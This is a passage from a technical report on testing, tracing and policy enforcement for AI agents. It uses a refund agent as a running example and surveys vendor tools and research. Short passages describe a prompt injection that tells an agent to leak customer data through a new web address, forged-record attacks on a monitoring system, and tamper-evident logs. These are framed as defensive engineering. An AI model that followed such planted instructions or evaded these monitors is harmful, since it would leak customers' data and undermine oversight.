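None of these tests requires knowing what a customer wanted. A test can check whether the harness parses a valid refund call correctly, and the harness code is the same for every user. The difficulty of finding an oracle therefore can't explain much of this gap, but the effort of writing tests can.

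Results from HarnessTester, Xiong and colleagues' own tool, give some support to this view. The tool uses a language model to write tests, and it found 122 faults in the latest versions of the agents, 69 of which the developers had confirmed. It caught only 43 of 250 known past faults, though the best existing tool caught two. Xiong and colleagues didn't measure ordinary programs in the same way, so their results don't show that agents are less well tested than other software.

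### What the platforms now offer

Companies that host agents now also sell ways to check them. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Evaluations is now generally available* (2026) announced a service with 13 built-in evaluators for qualities such as helpfulness, safety and task completion. The service can score a sample of live traces or run prepared tests. Judge models do the scoring, according to AWS's *Evaluate agent performance with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Evaluations*.

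For prepared tests, the customer writes scenarios in a format that AWS's *Dataset evaluations* describes. A scenario for the lamp refund might be:

```
{
  "scenario_id": "broken-brass-lamp",
  "turns": [{
    "input": "please refund the broken brass lamp from my last order",
    "expected_response": "I have refunded the brass lamp, 40 euros."
  }],
  "expected_trajectory": ["lookup_last_order", "get_refund_policy",
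                          "issue_refund"],
  "assertions": ["Agent refunds item 1 and nothing else"]
}
```

Only the scenario's name and the customer's message are required. The expected trajectory lists tool names without arguments, so a refund for the wrong lamp, the ceramic one, would still match it. The assertion is written in plain language, and a judge model compares it with the trace. The judge would probably catch the wrong lamp, but not a refund that the payment service confirmed but never made. To catch that, the shop would have to write its own check that reads the payment records, which the evaluation service supports in Python or JavaScript.

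AWS can also block an action before it happens. Constellation Research's *AWS adds AI agent policy, evaluation tools to Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a feature that enforces policies customers write in ordinary language. The shop could use it for the 50-euro approval limit.

Anthropic's hosted agent service can check an agent's outcomes as part of the run. *Claude Managed Agents*, which introduced the service, described these checks as available only in research preview. They have since moved to public beta, according to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*.

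In the procedure described in Anthropic's *Define outcomes*, the customer describes the task and supplies a rubric. When the agent finishes, a grader with a separate context window judges the result against each criterion. If the result falls short, the agent receives the grader's explanation and tries again. The default limit is three rounds, and the maximum is 20. In an example from *Outcomes* (Nowicki and Bhat, 2026), the grader opens every source cited in a research brief and checks each quotation.

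Anthropic's grader requires a rubric. Anthropic suggests that customers without one show Claude a good example and have it work out the criteria. This saves time but carries the same risk as letting an agent write its own tests.

The run can also end without passing, if the agent runs out of rounds. The session becomes idle either way, so the shop's code has to read the grader's result as well as wait for the session to end.

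Microsoft lets customers write their own graders for agents built in Copilot Studio, and its *Custom graders in Copilot Studio* describes an evaluation as a way for customers to define what "good" means for their agent. Google tests its own open-source agent, Gemini CLI. Dai and colleagues found that these tests check, among other things, whether the agent chooses the expected sequence of tools. A customer with a different agent would need different tests.

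OpenAI has moved in the opposite direction. Its platform included tools for scoring outputs, and its *Trace grading* describes a way to score the full log of an agent's decisions and tool calls. On 3 June 2026, it announced that it would shut down its Evals platform. *Deprecations* gives 31 October as the date existing evaluations became read-only, and OpenAI set the shutdown for 30 November. OpenAI (2026) recommends Promptfoo, an open-source program that developers can run on their own machines or automatically after each code change. Customers have to do more of the work themselves, but they can take their tests to another platform.

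### Which explanations have evidence

The platforms can run and score tests, but the customer still has to specify what counts as correct. There are five plausible explanations for why verification lags behind execution, though most combine documented facts with an untested conclusion.

| Explanation | Documented | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Execution is the same for every customer, but correctness isn't | Some teams can't use one benchmark for all clients | Vendors concentrate on execution for this reason |
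| Running an agent produces traces, but someone has to write the tests | Anthropic logs every run, but customers must supply a rubric | Teams stop at traces because they take less work |
| Checking costs people and compute | Agent builders and code reviewers report both | How much checking teams skip because of the cost |
| Vendors charge for usage | Published prices | Vendors neglect checks because of how they charge |
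| The customer is responsible for the result | Customers define the task and the guardrails | Vendors would check more if they paid for mistakes |

The best evidence for the first explanation comes from Pan and colleagues' interviews. One team builds voice agents that use each client's own tools and local way of speaking, so no standard benchmark fits them all. Teams in regulated fields with little public data spent months collecting and labelling examples. Feedback on an insurance agent arrives late, as financial losses or delays in approving a patient's treatment. Coding agents are an exception, because software can compile the code and run its tests within minutes.

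The design of agent platforms makes traces easier to get than tests. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes a session log that records every model call, tool call and result, so a customer gets a trace by running the agent. Some evaluation is almost as easy, since AWS can score live traces for helpfulness without an expected answer. But without one, a judge can't determine facts specific to the task, such as which lamp was broken.

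Tests also need upkeep. AWS's *Testing, evaluation, and validation frameworks* warns that if teams never refresh their test data, scores can stay good while real failures go unnoticed.

The best-supported explanation is the effort that checking requires. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), Lyu, Williams and colleagues interviewed 20 people who build software engineering agents, most of them at large technology companies. Eighteen said they had no reliable way to tell whether their agent's output was good, even though code is easier to test than most work. One said that public benchmarks became useless within about three months because developers deliberately optimised for them. Another said most of the effort went into test environments, though others see only a dataset and a score.

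A third considered it too expensive to run the full evaluation after every code change. The shop would face the same problem if it changed its agent daily. It handles about 333 refunds a day and needs 299 runs without a failure to rule out a failure rate of 1 percent, so testing each version this way would almost double its number of runs.

In the same interviews, though, some teams said they now define their evaluations before they build anything and use them to guide each change. One had benchmarks for "almost every feature", and another had a data-science team that ran evaluations after every deployment. Teams verify despite the high cost when they have no other way to tell whether a change has helped.

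### Code review as a measure of the human cost

The best figures on human checking come from code review, in which a developer reads a colleague's pull request before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal to use AI to double completed pull requests per engineer within a year. The company reached it after ten months.

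The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The company made up much of the difference with automated review:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

By these figures, people looked at about 2.4 times as many pull requests in total as before (3.1 × 0.68 / 0.89). But the median reviewer still commented on only about three a month, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled.

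It is unclear whether the product suffered. The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly. The automated reviewers may have caught what people would have caught, or the human reviews that disappeared may never have caught much. There could also be harm that reversals don't reveal, because He and colleagues' measures miss many defects, service failures and code that is hard to maintain. The company gave its developers unlimited budgets for AI tools, so its gains are probably larger than most companies'.

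Reviewers elsewhere report the same pressure. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8 percent of 239 reviewers said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, many of them prominent AI developers, where human reviewers wrote fewer comments per thousand lines of code over time on both human-written and AI-written changes.

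Automated review may not relieve the pressure much. In the survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers who used AI review didn't find it easier to keep up. However, the developers with the most to review may also be the most likely to adopt it, which could hide a benefit.

### When skipping the check pays

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build an economic theory around this bottleneck. The cost of automating a task falls as computing gets cheaper and knowledge accumulates. The cost of verifying the result depends on human time and experience, which don't become cheaper in the same way. As the two costs move apart, work falls into four zones:

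| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| Hard to automate | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

In the Runaway Risk Zone, a company can profit from using agents without verifying their work, because it keeps the savings while other people bear part of the harm. A simple version of the argument works for the shop. Suppose its agent wrongly refuses 6 percent of the refund requests it turns down, and each mistake costs a customer 40 euros. Checking a refusal takes an employee five minutes, or about 2 euros in wages:

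```
average loss per unchecked refusal = 0.06 × 40 = 2.40 euros
cost of checking one refusal                   = 2.00 euros
```

Verifying an agent's output prevents more loss than it costs, but the platform pays for the verification while its customers bear the losses. The platform therefore saves money by not verifying, unless enough customers complain or leave.

Catalini and colleagues don't measure either cost. Their theory is more convincing for open tasks, like the report on why refunds rose in March, where a person has to read the result. For a refund, a program can compare the payment records with the postconditions, so people write the check once instead of spending time on every run. Catalini and colleagues also warn that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence, because both may have the same blind spots. That concern is valid for judge models but doesn't apply to a comparison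 of two database entries.

The theory also helps in judging the last two explanations, pricing and responsibility. Usage pricing is a weak explanation for missing checks. Anthropic's hosted service costs its usual rates per token plus 8 cents per hour of active session, according to *Managed Agents*, a third-party guide from Knowledge Space. A vendor that charges this way earns as much from a wrong refund as from a right one, but grading and revision use tokens too, so it should be happy to sell more of both.

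Responsibility is a more plausible explanation, although the evidence is indirect. Anthropic describes its service as one where users define the task, tools and guardrails, and Anthropic runs the agent. If the agent refunds the wrong lamp, the shop probably bears the cost. Catalini and colleagues expect some companies to start selling finished results and insuring them, which would make the vendor pay for mistakes. Such a vendor would have good reason to check every refund, but it would first need access to the payment records and an agreement with the shop on what counts as a correct refund.

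## Choosing tools: what is available and how mature it is

Choosing a platform doesn't determine which tools the shop uses to record runs, test results and find faults. Vendors publish many comparisons of these tools, but they mostly count features. A tool can have every listed feature and still fail to detect a fault like the sub-agent's refund for the wrong lamp.

### Eight criteria, and how to test them

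The shop can judge a tool by eight criteria and try out each of them on the lamp refund before it signs a contract:

| Criterion | Test |
|---|---|
| Stable data format | Upgrade the tracing library in a test copy and see which dashboards break |
| Complete capture across sub-agents | Move the policy check to a sub-agent and count the spans |
| Replay | Run the recorded request again with a photo of the other lamp |
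| Checks attached to traces | Start at the refund's span and find the result of the payment check |
| Decision and permission fields | List last month's refunds that rested on an assumption, with the approval limit in force |
| Tamper evidence | Edit one old log entry and see whether anyone would notice |
| Export without lock-in | Move a month of runs to another tool, with their content and scores |
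| Independent evidence that it finds faults | Plant 20 known faults and count how many it finds |

The last test uses only 20 faults, so a tool that finds them all could still miss up to about 14 percent of similar ones (1 − 0.05^(1/20), the same calculation as for the acceptance tests). The test still shows more than a vendor's demonstration can, because the vendor chooses its own examples.

Replay depends on the model provider as well as the tool. For example, Anthropic announced in its *Claude Platform release notes* on 30 September 2026 that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 from its API on 30 November. A firm that keeps its logs for six months may therefore hold records of decisions that it can no longer replay on the same model.

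Claude Fable 5.2 restricts replays further, because its API returns an error if the harness edits an earlier message and then sends back the model's reasoning from a later turn. Someone who swaps the customer's photo and resumes the run halfway would have to remove that reasoning first, so the replay would no longer match the original conditions. The reasoning blocks also work only in the account that produced them or a linked one, so an outside auditor with an unlinked account cannot replay the run exactly.

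### The state of the OpenTelemetry conventions

Most of the tools rely on OpenTelemetry, and the names in the lamp refund's trace come from its conventions. The project formed a working group for generative AI in April 2024, according to Greptime (2026), a database vendor. The group began with conventions for model calls and later added agents, tool calls through MCP, recorded content and evaluation results.

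In June 2026, OpenTelemetry moved these conventions from its main collection into their own repository so that they could change on their own schedule. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, an article for the vendor TrueFoundry, reports that the new repository had no official release as of 21 August. The main collection now lists the old definitions as deprecated because they have moved, not because OpenTelemetry has abandoned them.

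The conventions still had the status "Development" on 4 December 2026, more than two and a half years after the group started. On that date, *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry* (Holloran, 2026) advised developers to pin their library versions because names can change.

The methods for transferring traces are more mature. Tools exchange traces through OTLP, OpenTelemetry's protocol for sending monitoring data, which works regardless of the field names. On 27 October, OpenTelemetry (2026) released version 1 of its transformation language, which teams use to rename or edit fields before storage. OpenTelemetry promises that existing statements will keep working throughout version 1.

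### What an unstable format costs

The most obvious problem is broken queries. If an update renames a field, dashboards can show zeros without an error, as Groves warns, and an alert based on the old name will never go off.

Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems*, libraries that use version 1.36.0 or earlier should keep their existing names by default and produce the latest ones only if the user sets an environment variable. This transition plan reduces sudden breaks, but a team with an old library in its harness and a new one in its sub-agent could get both old and new names in one trace.

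Even a field with an agreed name can have two meanings. Providers let customers reuse the processed start of a prompt from a cache at a lower price. The conventions count these cached tokens as input, as OpenAI's own figure does, but Holloran points out that Anthropic's `input_tokens` covers only the uncached part. Suppose a call to Claude Sonnet 5.5 has 50,000 input tokens, 45,000 of them from the cache. At October's prices of 2 dollars per million ordinary tokens and 10 cents per million cached ones, the options are:

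| How the dashboard counts | Tokens shown | Input cost shown |
|---|---|---|
| Copies Anthropic's `input_tokens` | 5,000 | 1.00 cents |
| Adds cached tokens but charges the full price | 50,000 | 10.00 cents |
| Adds cached tokens at their own price | 50,000 | 1.45 cents |

The first mistake also interferes with the check for missing spans. If the shop compares billed tokens with logged tokens, a complete trace could appear to be missing 90 percent of its input.

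Teams also spend time translating data between products. Claude Code, for example, records the conversation, requested model and tool call under the standard names. But it leaves out agent names and standard token counts, and its spans have names such as `claude_code.tool`. Honeycomb gives its customers a configuration that fills these in, because its timeline groups spans by agent and labels any span without a name "Unknown".

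Someone also has to maintain the tracing code for each agent framework. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes this as substantial engineering work and reports a trial in which a team of agents does much of it. The agents inspect a framework, propose a plan, write the code and check the resulting spans with Weaver. Engineers review the plan and the code.

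The shop doesn't need to wait for a stable release. It can use the OpenTelemetry Collector, a program that receives and forwards spans, to translate every incoming field to the shop's own fixed names. When a convention changes, the shop has to update one configuration instead of every dashboard.

### Anthropic's trace export

Hosted agents are harder to trace because the customer doesn't control the machine they run on. On 14 October 2026, Anthropic's *Trace agents with OpenTelemetry on the Claude Platform* (2026) announced a way to export their traces. The export is in beta and covers single model requests and sessions of Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted agent service.

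Anthropic's client libraries for seven programming languages produce some of the spans in the customer's own program. The API produces others on Anthropic's side, once the customer has entered a destination in the Claude Console. In November, Anthropic added the MLflow service of the data company Databricks as a destination (Daws, 2026, *Anthropic adds Databricks MLflow for native Claude traces*). According to Honeycomb's documentation, these traces already use the standard names, so they don't need the translation that Claude Code's traces need.

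The export is especially important for sub-agents. In August, LangChain's instructions for tracing Managed Agents in LangSmith warned that its wrapper recorded only a session's top-level events. Sub-agents' events arrived in a separate stream that the wrapper didn't read. A team that installed such a wrapper before October should repeat the sub-agent test with the new export and compare the span counts.

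Developers who run agents on their own machines can use Anthropic's Agent SDK, which has separate tracing, also in beta. A sub-agent's spans appear under the parent agent's tool call, so the whole run forms one trace. The SDK also passes the trace identifiers to every shell command, so if a script started by the agent produces its own spans, they join the same trace. This reduces the blind spot of wrappers described earlier.

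According to Anthropic, the SDK sends no telemetry by default, and developers who turn it on must separately enable the content of prompts and tool calls. If the receiving server is down, the agent keeps running and the SDK drops the data without an error. The SDK sends traces every five seconds, so a crash can lose the last few seconds of traces, which are often the ones an investigator needs. The shop's hourly test request would reveal a failed export.

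Trace export is at a similar stage on other platforms. Salesforce's *Export Agentforce Session Tracing Data (Beta)* describes a beta feature that exports a complete agent session in OpenTelemetry's format, and UiPath's *Agents release notes* (2026) list trace export as a public preview since February.

### Four kinds of tool

Langfuse, Arize Phoenix and MLflow are open-source tools that store and display traces. OpenLLMetry is also open source but only produces spans, so a team needs somewhere to send them. LangSmith comes from the company behind the LangChain framework, while Braintrust and Weave focus on evaluating and comparing versions of an application. Datadog and Grafana are general monitoring suites that companies already use for websites and databases. Researchers use Inspect Scout and Docent to search the transcripts of finished runs for particular behaviours.

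| Criterion | Open-source tracing | Framework and evaluation products | Monitoring suites | Transcript readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable data format | Stable transport, changing names | Stable transport, changing names | Stable transport, changing names | Depends on the transcript |
| Capture across sub-agents | Only what the agent sends | Only what the agent or wrapper sends | Only what the agent sends | Only what the transcript contains |
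| Replay | Needs stored content and a harness that can replay | Same | Same | Not their purpose |
| Checks attached to traces | Good | Best, since this is their main purpose | Can display results from other tools | Good, but after the run |
| Decision and permission fields | The team adds its own | The team adds its own | The team adds its own | Can search for them in text |
| Tamper evidence | Add separately | Add separately | Add separately | Add separately |
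| Export without lock-in | Best if the team hosts the data | Test before buying | Test before buying | Good if the team keeps the files |
| Evidence of fault finding | Plant faults | Plant faults | Plant faults | Log reading has found real faults in benchmarks |

The ratings describe each group as a whole, and individual products within a group differ. The last row reflects what researchers have tested. Kirgis and colleagues found faulty tasks by reading benchmark logs, and the studies of AgentRx, DeFA and RecordRoute tested only those methods. These results can't be applied to a commercial product that advertises a similar function.

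A shared transport makes it easy to try several tools. Docker's documentation gives OTLP addresses for LangSmith and for Langfuse, including self-hosted copies running version 3.22.0 or later, and Braintrust accepts the same format. Anthropic's *Observability with OpenTelemetry* also lists Honeycomb, Datadog and Grafana as possible destinations. The shop can send every span to two of them for a month and compare the results.

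A product that accepts OTLP doesn't necessarily let customers export all their data. Reviewers' labels, judge scores and test cases often exist only inside the product, and they take more work to replace than the traces. A team should send a copy of each span to its own storage and export the labels regularly.

Owners and licences change too. The cloud company CoreWeave bought Weights & Biases, which makes Weave, in 2025. Anthropic's client libraries switched from the MIT licence to Apache 2.0 in their October 2026 versions. That switch makes little difference to most users, but a project can also move some features under a commercial licence. A team should read the licence of the version it installs and check whether self-hosted copies include the features it needs.

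### Whether a monitoring tool should stop violations

All of these tools show a violation after it has happened. *Governance-Aware Agent Telemetry for Closed-Loop Enforcement in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Pathak and Jain, 2026) calls this the "observe-but-do-not-act" gap. In its example, an agent sends European customers' personal data to a computer in the United States. The transfer takes milliseconds, so a dashboard that shows it 15 seconds later can't prevent it.

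GAAT adds fields to each span that record the kind of data, its jurisdiction and the agents it has passed through. A rule engine checks each span against 25 policies. The system then allows the action, raises an alert, flags the action, redirects it or isolates the agent, depending on how serious the violation is and how many the agent has committed recently.

Pathak and Jain tested this on five agents that process orders in an online shop. They ran 500 operations ten times, with 25 deliberate violations each time, and compared GAAT with four other set-ups:

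| Set-up | Violations prevented | Wrong interventions in legitimate operations |
|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry with a Langfuse dashboard | 27.1% | 0.0% |
| Authorization rules written in AWS Cedar | 76.8% | 2.5% |
| Checks on each agent's inputs and outputs | 78.8% | 4.2% |
| Central gateway that checks calls before they run | 89.4% | 1.8% |
| GAAT | 98.3% | 0.9% |

The comparison is weaker than the percentages make it look. It rests on 250 violations that the researchers invented, and 98.3 percent of 250 isn't a whole number, so the published figures are not quite consistent. It is also unclear how a dashboard with no automatic enforcement could prevent anything. More importantly, none of the other set-ups received GAAT's information about where data had come from, so the experiment probably shows the value of that information more than the value of placing enforcement in the monitoring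 system.

Some violations can be detected only from a record of the whole path that data takes between agents. For example, an order agent passes a European address to a shipping agent, which is allowed. The shipping agent then passes it to an analytics agent in the United States, which is not. A check on the second transfer would allow it because the check has access to the address but not its origin.

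The reply to Pathak and Jain is that the harness should block actions before they run. Their measurements support this for payments. GAAT typically intervenes 127 milliseconds after a span ends, and the `issue_refund` span ends only after the payment service has responded. GAAT could then stop the agent's next step, but the refund for the wrong lamp would already have been issued. The method suits violations that develop over several steps, because it can still stop the later ones.

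Deloitte describes a layer of this kind, which evaluates an agent's proposed actions before they reach critical systems and which the agent can't bypass. Anthropic's hosted service already has a narrow version. Since 7 October, its agents can fetch a web address only if that address has appeared earlier in the session, for example in a user's message or a search result. If hidden instructions tell an agent to put a customer's details into a new address and open it, the service returns an error instead of sending the data, even if nobody has detected the attack.

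A harness that checks one call at a time would still miss the address that passes through three agents. To catch it, the harness has to record where the data came from and pass that record along with each call, so that the last gateway can check the origin before the transfer. Pathak and Jain's extra fields are useful for this even if a team never installs their enforcement system.

A tracing tool doesn't need to block anything, but it should record what the harness blocked and why. The OpenTelemetry standard defines no fields for the outcome of a permission check, so Kube Agentic Networking's *0033 Observability*, a proposal for agents on Kubernetes, adds its own. Anthropic's Agent SDK also uses its own field names to log whether each tool call was allowed. OpenLIT, another tracing tool, can display recent violations with the agent, tool, policy and verdict. A team that combines such products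 will have to translate between their fields.

### A verdict for each function

| Function | State in December 2026 | What the team still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing | Ready for production, apart from the field names | Pin versions, translate names, test sub-agents |
| Form checks | The most mature function | Write the schema and validate values |
| Outcome tests | Tools can run them but can't supply the right answer | Write postconditions and connect the authoritative records |
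| Judge models | Useful after calibration | Label runs and repeat this when the agent or judge changes |
| Decision records | Mostly custom work | Add fields to tool schemas and log permissions in the harness |
| Fault finding | Good enough for a shortlist | Have a person confirm the cause |

Tracing and outcome tests are easy to confuse in a product description. OpenTelemetry defines an event called `gen_ai.evaluation.result`, which attaches a score and an explanation to a span. As Wang notes, the event only records the result in the trace, and something else has to produce it. A tool can therefore fully support this event without including any test that reads the shop's payment records.

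Buying a product helps least with decision records. A general tool can store a field named `basis`, but it doesn't come with the shop's rule that "photo_match" is an acceptable basis for refunding a lamp and "assumption" isn't. The programming is simple, though, since the shop needs a few extra fields in one schema and a database table with one row per refund.

### A minimum set-up for a small team

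The lamp shop, with 10,000 refunds a month and perhaps two developers, could start with six things:

1. **One tracing tool that accepts OTLP.** If the shop already pays for a monitoring suite, it should use that. If customers' messages have to stay on its own servers, a self-hosted open-source tool fits better.
2. **Every run, with the arguments and results of tool calls.** At eight spans of 30 KB each, a month of refunds takes 2.4 GB, so there is no need for sampling.
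3. **A strict schema and the five refund rules in the harness,** with a fixed label on each payment request to prevent double refunds.
4. **A program that checks postconditions P1 to P6 after every refund** and alerts a person when one fails.
5. **Interpretation fields in the refund tool,** with a rule that sends every "assumption" back to the customer as a question.
6. **A set of 60 varied test refunds before each release,** to which the shop adds every real failure.

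Someone should also read 50 random runs a week. At five minutes each, this takes about four hours, and it may reveal problems that no check covers. The shop can do without a judge model at first, because the postconditions check the actions that involve money and the weekly reading is enough to notice a bad tone.

If the developers have time for only half the list, they should start with the third and fourth items, which stop or reveal wrong payments even when the trace is incomplete. Even a complete trace of a wrong refund helps only after someone complains.

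### A minimum set-up for a regulated firm

A lender whose agent assesses loan applications needs all of this and has to be able to prove it to outsiders.

The lender should route every consequential action through a gateway that blocks it if the record or the permission is missing. When Pathak and Jain attacked their system with forged records, 18.4 percent got through when the system allowed unverified actions, compared with 1.3 percent when it refused them. Refusing them also made the system 8.2 percent less available during the attack. The lender can limit this loss by applying the strict rule only to decisions about applicants, not to searches.

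**Identity.** By default, the Agent SDK's logs identify the service's credential, which is the same for every customer. The lender itself has to add the applicant, the employee and the authority behind each action.

To find missing records, the lender should first compare its log with the loan system's own list of decisions, as the shop does with its payment records. A statistical model can help with events that no such list covers. Pathak and Jain trained one on 8,000 normal runs to learn which events usually follow each other. It detected 92.3 percent of deliberate omissions, compared with 71 percent for simple limits on the number of events. Most of the omissions it missed involved retries and fallbacks that it hadn't seen in training.

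**Tamper evidence.** The lender should link its decision records in a hash chain and give the latest hash to an outside party. Microsoft's *AGT Audit and Compliance Specification* defines such a chain for policy decisions and allows the storage backend to be swapped. Using it could save the lender from designing its own format.

**Agents from other companies.** Forrester's *Does Your ‘Agent Governance’ End Up Governing Everything But The Agent Itself?* warns that an agent bought from a vendor may expose neither its plan nor its actions, so the customer has to rely on the vendor's claims about its behavior. The lender should require trace export in the contract. If a vendor refuses, the lender should let the agent act only through the lender's own gateway, which at least records its actions.

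People who didn't build the agent should have read access to its records, label the cases used to calibrate any judge model, and plant known faults to measure how many the whole process catches.

**Hosting.** Many regulated firms want to keep both the agent and its records on machines they control. Anthropic's *Operate Claude Managed Agents inside your security perimeter* (2026) introduced a version of Managed Agents for a customer's own cloud or data centre in November, but only as a private beta. Even when a firm hosts the agent itself, the agent's data may go elsewhere. Anthropic retains data from Claude Fable 5.2 for 30 days unless it expressly agrees otherwise, so a lender whose rules forbid this has to obtain an exception or choose another model before it compares tracing tools.
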